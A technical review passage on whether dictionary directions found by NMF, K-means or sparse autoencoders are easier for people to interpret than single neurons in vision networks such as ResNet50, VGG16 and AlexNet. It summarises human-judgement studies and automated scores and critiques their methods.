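Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) suits layers with ReLU because their activations are never negative, as *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) explains. It starts with a matrix *A* whose rows are activation vectors. It then looks for a matrix *D* whose columns are the *k* directions, and a matrix *Z* that gives the amount of each direction in each vector. The objective is to minimise

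‖*A* − *ZD*ᵀ‖, with no negative entries in *Z* or *D*,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose three photographs have the activation vectors (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 4) and (2, 2, 2). NMF can fit them exactly with two directions, using (2, 1, 0) for the first photograph, twice (0, 1, 2) for the second, and one of each for the third. Both directions include the middle neuron. NMF can't produce a direction such as "cat minus dog", because it doesn't allow negative numbers. *CRAFT* (2022), which uses NMF to explain image classifiers, says this constraint also encourages solutions with many zeros. According to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues found NMF's concepts more interpretable than those from PCA or from K-means, which groups similar activation vectors.

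A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce a layer's activation vectors. It first calculates how much of each direction is present in a vector **a**,

**z** = ReLU(*W***a** + **b**),

and then rebuilds the vector as **â** = **c** + *z*₁**d**₁ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ, where **d**₁ to **d**ₘ are the dictionary's directions and **c** is a constant. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

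|**a** − **â**|² + λ(*z*₁ + … + *z*ₘ).

The second term penalises activity, so training pushes the autoencoder to use few directions for each vector. In the example with wheels, fur and text, the wheel image has the activation vector (0.71, 0.71). Writing this vector along the neuron axes gives a penalty of 1.41λ, compared with λ along the wheel direction.

Sparse coding, an older method, has almost the same objective as a sparse autoencoder. *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015) explains that sparse coding searches for the best **z** separately for every vector, whereas an autoencoder calculates **z** with one learned function. Autoencoders often have far more directions than the layer has neurons, such as the one in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which has 8,192 directions for activation vectors with 768 entries.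 Training can also take a lot of data. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) sampled ten positions from every ImageNet training image and trained on 5 billion activation vectors, counting repeats.

### How well people predict single neurons

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well people can interpret neurons in nine networks, which ranged from GoogLeNet to much larger recent models but did not include AlexNet. In each trial, a volunteer saw nine images that excited a neuron strongly and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new images excited it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study collected more than 130,000 responses across 767 neurons.

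People were right about 80% of the time in every network. Larger networks and those trained on more data were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The 80% accuracy is encouraging for explanations based on neurons, but the task was easy because one new image came from the very top of the neuron's activation range and the other from the very bottom.

The researchers repeated the task on two versions of ResNet-50 with less extreme images. Accuracy dropped sharply even when the new images came from around the 99th percentile of the neuron's values, and the neurons that were easiest to predict in the original task were not reliably the easiest in the harder one. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder task is fair because each neuron's values form a single smooth distribution, which suggests that strong and weaker responses reflect the same behaviour. But images of different things can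 have overlapping values, so a single smooth distribution doesn't guarantee this.

### Neurons against dictionary directions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of task to compare neurons with dictionary directions. They tested ResNet50 and VGG16, both trained on ImageNet, in three experiments with 481 participants and 16,835 responses. The analysis includes only the 392 people who passed the attention and performance checks. Each person saw only neurons or only dictionary directions.

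The researchers chose 80 neurons from 43 layers of ResNet50 and 80 from 11 layers of VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used CRAFT to fit ten directions to the layer's activations for those images. They then paired the neuron with the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten, which represented the most common pattern among those images.

In the first experiment, volunteers could sometimes find the answer by elimination, without knowing what the neuron detected. If all the weakly activating images showed monkeys and one of the two new images also did, the other was probably right. The second and third experiments therefore used weakly activating images from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories if necessary. Colin and colleagues say this only partly solved the problem.

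| Experiment | Network | Weakly activating images | Correct for neurons | Correct for dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary directions did better than neurons in all three experiments, and the margins of error for the averages are only about 1.5 percentage points. The gap in ResNet50 was larger when the categories were similar, so shortcuts based on category don't seem to explain the advantage.

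The researchers also checked how much the network uses each direction, by multiplying the direction's value by the rate at which the class score changes with it. If the value is 2 and the score rises by 0.3 for each increase of 1 in the value, the importance is 0.6. In ResNet50, dictionary directions and neurons did not differ significantly in importance. In VGG16, dictionary directions were slightly more important. The researchers made this check after choosing the directions, so they did not match individual pairs for importance. The importance is also a local estimate, and removing a direction could change the class score by a different amount.

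### What the comparison favours

The way the researchers choose directions probably favors the dictionary. Suppose 180 of a neuron's top 300 images show wheels and 120 show fur. If the dictionary separates the two, the researchers will choose the wheel direction. People will find this direction more coherent than the neuron, but explaining the neuron fully would also take at least one direction for fur, which the experiment doesn't test.

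Colin and colleagues considered picking one of the ten directions at random, but it might capture only noise. They also considered picking the most important one, but this would favour the dictionary, because they hadn't chosen the neurons for importance. These are good reasons for their rule, but they could also have applied it to neurons, by picking the neuron that was most often the strongest for the same 300 images, after adjusting for scale. If this neuron were as readable as the dictionary direction, the gain would come from the way the direction was chosen rather than from combining neurons. PCs chosen in the same way would be another useful control.

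The scores may also overstate how well people understood either kind of direction. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each neuron's range, which give almost no information about what excites it. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by working out what the neuron didn't respond to. The baseline for the original task in ResNet-50 is therefore closer to 60% than to 50%. Dictionary directions might have a different baseline from neurons, which could widen or narrow the gap between them.

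Ten directions fitted to 300 images also can't show that a layer stores more features than it has neurons, because they could be ordinary combinations of neurons that a rotation of the layer's axes would separate. The experiment supports the narrower claim that people often recognise a pattern more easily in a chosen combination of neurons than in a single neuron. Colin and colleagues leave dictionaries for whole layers to future work.

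### The choice of basis can change which network looks more readable

With dictionary directions, people scored higher on ResNet50 (85.1%) than on VGG16 (81.5%). With neurons, they scored 76.2% on ResNet50 and 77.1% on VGG16, a difference that was not significant. An earlier automated comparison rated VGG16's neurons slightly higher than ResNet50's. Someone who looked only at neurons would conclude that the two networks are about equally readable, or that VGG16 is slightly more readable.

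Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 has more superposition, which makes its neurons a worse guide to its features. To test this, they measured how close each dictionary direction **d** is to a single neuron in a layer of *p* neurons:

*H* = (√*p* − |**d**|₁/|**d**|₂) / (√*p* − 1).

Here |**d**|₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and |**d**|₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. *H* is 1 for a single neuron and 0 for a direction that weights all neurons equally. *H* averaged 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16.

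Both averages are far from the score of a single neuron. If a direction gives equal weight to *m* neurons and none to the rest, |**d**|₁/|**d**|₂ is √*m*. In a layer of 256 neurons, a score of 0.45 would correspond to about 86 equally weighted neurons, and 0.40 to 100. The difference between the networks fits the superposition explanation, but it is small, and a direction can involve many neurons without any superposition. ResNet50 also uses batch normalisation, which considerably reduced the number of readable neurons in a scene-trained AlexNet.

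The reported margins of error reflect differences between participants. With only 80 neurons from each network, a different sample could change how the networks compare.

Colin and colleagues also report that the advantage of dictionary directions grows with depth. Accuracy on dictionary directions correlated positively with layer depth, at 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correcting for multiple tests. But a significant correlation for one basis and a non-significant one for the other doesn't establish that the gap grows. In VGG16, with 80 neurons and 80 directions, the difference between 0.38 and 0.24 could easily be due to chance.

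### Detecting object parts in VGG-16

An older study compared combinations of neurons with single neurons on new images, using labelled object parts instead of volunteers' choices. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, ran photographs of vehicles through an ImageNet-trained VGG-16. They took an activation vector from each image position, scaled it to length 1, and grouped the vectors with K-means. Each cluster's centre was a detector that fired when a new vector was close enough to it.

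These centres work like directions. If **a** has length 1 and **c** is a cluster's centre, the squared distance between them is

|**a** − **c**|² = 1 + |**c**|² − 2**c**·**a**.

Sorting image patches by their distance from the centre therefore gives the same order as sorting them by the weighted sum **c**·**a**.

For labelled points on cars, such as wheels and headlights, the best single neurons had a mean average precision of 38%, compared with 45% for the best clusters. For motorbikes, the figures were 35% and 45%. A classifier trained on labelled parts did better than the unlabelled clusters, reaching 58% for cars and 56% for motorbikes. For one of the seven kinds of point on cars, though, the best neuron did better than the best cluster, scoring 30% compared with 27%.

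Wang and colleagues fitted a separate dictionary to each class of vehicle, which gave the clusters an advantage over neurons. A car cluster only had to separate parts of cars from one another, whereas VGG-16's neurons are shared across 1,000 categories. But the clusters didn't do better because there were more of them to choose from, since the method started with as many clusters as neurons and then merged some.

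The researchers also judged about 70% of clusters to be visually coherent, compared with about 30% of neurons. Combining neurons therefore made the patches look more alike, but it didn't always isolate one part. Some clusters responded to several similar-looking parts, such as the centre of a bicycle wheel and the chain ring.

### An automatic score for neurons and dictionaries

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues applied the image-similarity score from *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* to 256 neurons in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the neurons with directions from PCA, independent component analysis, NMF, K-means and a sparse autoencoder.

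K-means scored highest, with a mean of −0.0159. The best sparse autoencoder scored −0.0188, also better than the neurons. The units are arbitrary, so these scores rank the methods but don't measure how much easier the directions would be for a person to understand. The researchers also checked the score against the human responses from Zimmermann and colleagues. The two agreed reasonably well in early layers of ResNet50 but less well in later ones, so the researchers compared the methods only in an early layer.

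K-means may have a built-in advantage on this score, which is higher for groups of images that look alike. K-means groups images with similar activation vectors, and in an early layer such images will often have similar colours and textures. Doubling the number of clusters from 256 to 512 didn't change the scores, so we can't tell from the score alone how many features the layer contains.

The comparison with an untrained network is a bigger problem for the superposition argument. Clusters were already more readable than neurons before training, when the network had learned no features to store in superposition. At least part of this gap must therefore come from the images, the architecture or the clustering method. Training shifted what the directions had in common from simple properties such as colour towards object category.

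The researchers also summed the activations of pairs of neurons, after putting them on the same scale. Most sums were less readable than the better neuron of the pair, but a good fraction were more readable. Pairing helped the most readable neurons least. This suggests that some neurons already work well as units of explanation, while others make more sense in combination.

### What a dictionary can get wrong

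Even an accurate dictionary can contain directions that don't correspond to the network's features. Suppose a layer has one neuron for wheels and one for headlights, and nothing is in superposition. Of the images with either, 90% have both and 10% have only one. With one direction per neuron, the average sparsity penalty on these images is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. Adding a third direction for "wheels and headlights" lowers it to 0.9 × 1.41 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.37, because a single direction can then represent both features when they appear together. Training a sparse autoencoder to reduce this penalty could therefore produce the third direction, even though the network stores only two features.

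*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes the general point that the directions a wider dictionary supplies are only candidates and may not be the trained model's features. An autoencoder can reconstruct activations even when its assumptions are wrong, for example when a feature lies on a curve rather than along a single direction.

The sparsity penalty also loses information. If an activation vector equals a dictionary direction of length 1, that direction's value *z* should be 1. With a penalty of strength λ, the autoencoder instead minimises (1 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which gives *z* = 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ = 0.2. Some newer autoencoders avoid this by limiting the number of active directions instead of penalising their values.

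In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that low reconstruction error is weak evidence of readability. They trained three kinds of sparse autoencoder on three vision transformers and three sets of photographs, 27 combinations in all. The autoencoders reproduced between 89% and 99% of the variance in the activations, but the missing variance could still affect the network's output.

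To score readability, the researchers divided images into patches and had one model describe each patch in words. A language model then used descriptions and their matching activations to guess what a direction represented, and used that guess to predict activations for patches from other images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the 27 combinations. Several other quality measures mostly did not agree with this score or with one another.

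The main comparison has no score for neurons, so these low correlations don't show that neurons would have done better. The written descriptions also leave out visual detail, so a direction can score badly even if people could recognise its pattern. In one test, scores based on people's predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with scores from the language model, but the test used only 14 images, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. One kind of autoencoder was also hardly sparse, with about half of its directions active at a time. The sparsest kind, with under 1% active, had correlations from 0.28 to 0.43.

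Dictionaries can also vary between runs. Colin and colleagues chose NMF for their 2024 study partly because the results of sparse autoencoders depend heavily on training settings. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies that found the directions fragile or unstable, and *Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposes a method to make them more stable. If two dictionaries fitted to the same layer disagree, their differences can't come from the network. Comparing dictionaries for two copies of AlexNet would therefore first require knowing how well two dictionaries for the same copy agree.

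### What may carry over to AlexNet

No one has published a dictionary for AlexNet, and the most similar network with good evidence is VGG16. Like AlexNet, it has convolutional layers with ReLU and max-pooling followed by three fully connected layers, and the version that Colin and colleagues tested was trained on ImageNet. NMF would work on AlexNet as it does on VGG16, because every layer except fc8 produces non-negative values. Some combinations of AlexNet's neurons would probably also be easier to recognise than the neurons themselves.

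The gap of 4.4 percentage points in VGG16 may not carry over to AlexNet. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers to AlexNet's five, and its last ones have 512 neurons each, compared with 256 in AlexNet's conv5. With fewer neurons, AlexNet might have to combine more features in each one, but it might also learn fewer features, since it classifies ImageNet less accurately. The trend with depth is even less certain to carry over, because AlexNet's conv5 and a VGG16 layer at the same relative depth do different amounts of processing. None of these results shows how a dictionary would compare with neurons in AlexNet's fc6 or fc7, where neurons seem hardest to interpret.

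Conv5 would be a good layer to test first, because researchers have already labelled, rotated and ablated its neurons. The rotation tests by Bau and colleagues compared those neurons only with random directions. A learned dictionary would provide directions fitted to the activations, and Network Dissection could score them on the same labelled images as the neurons.
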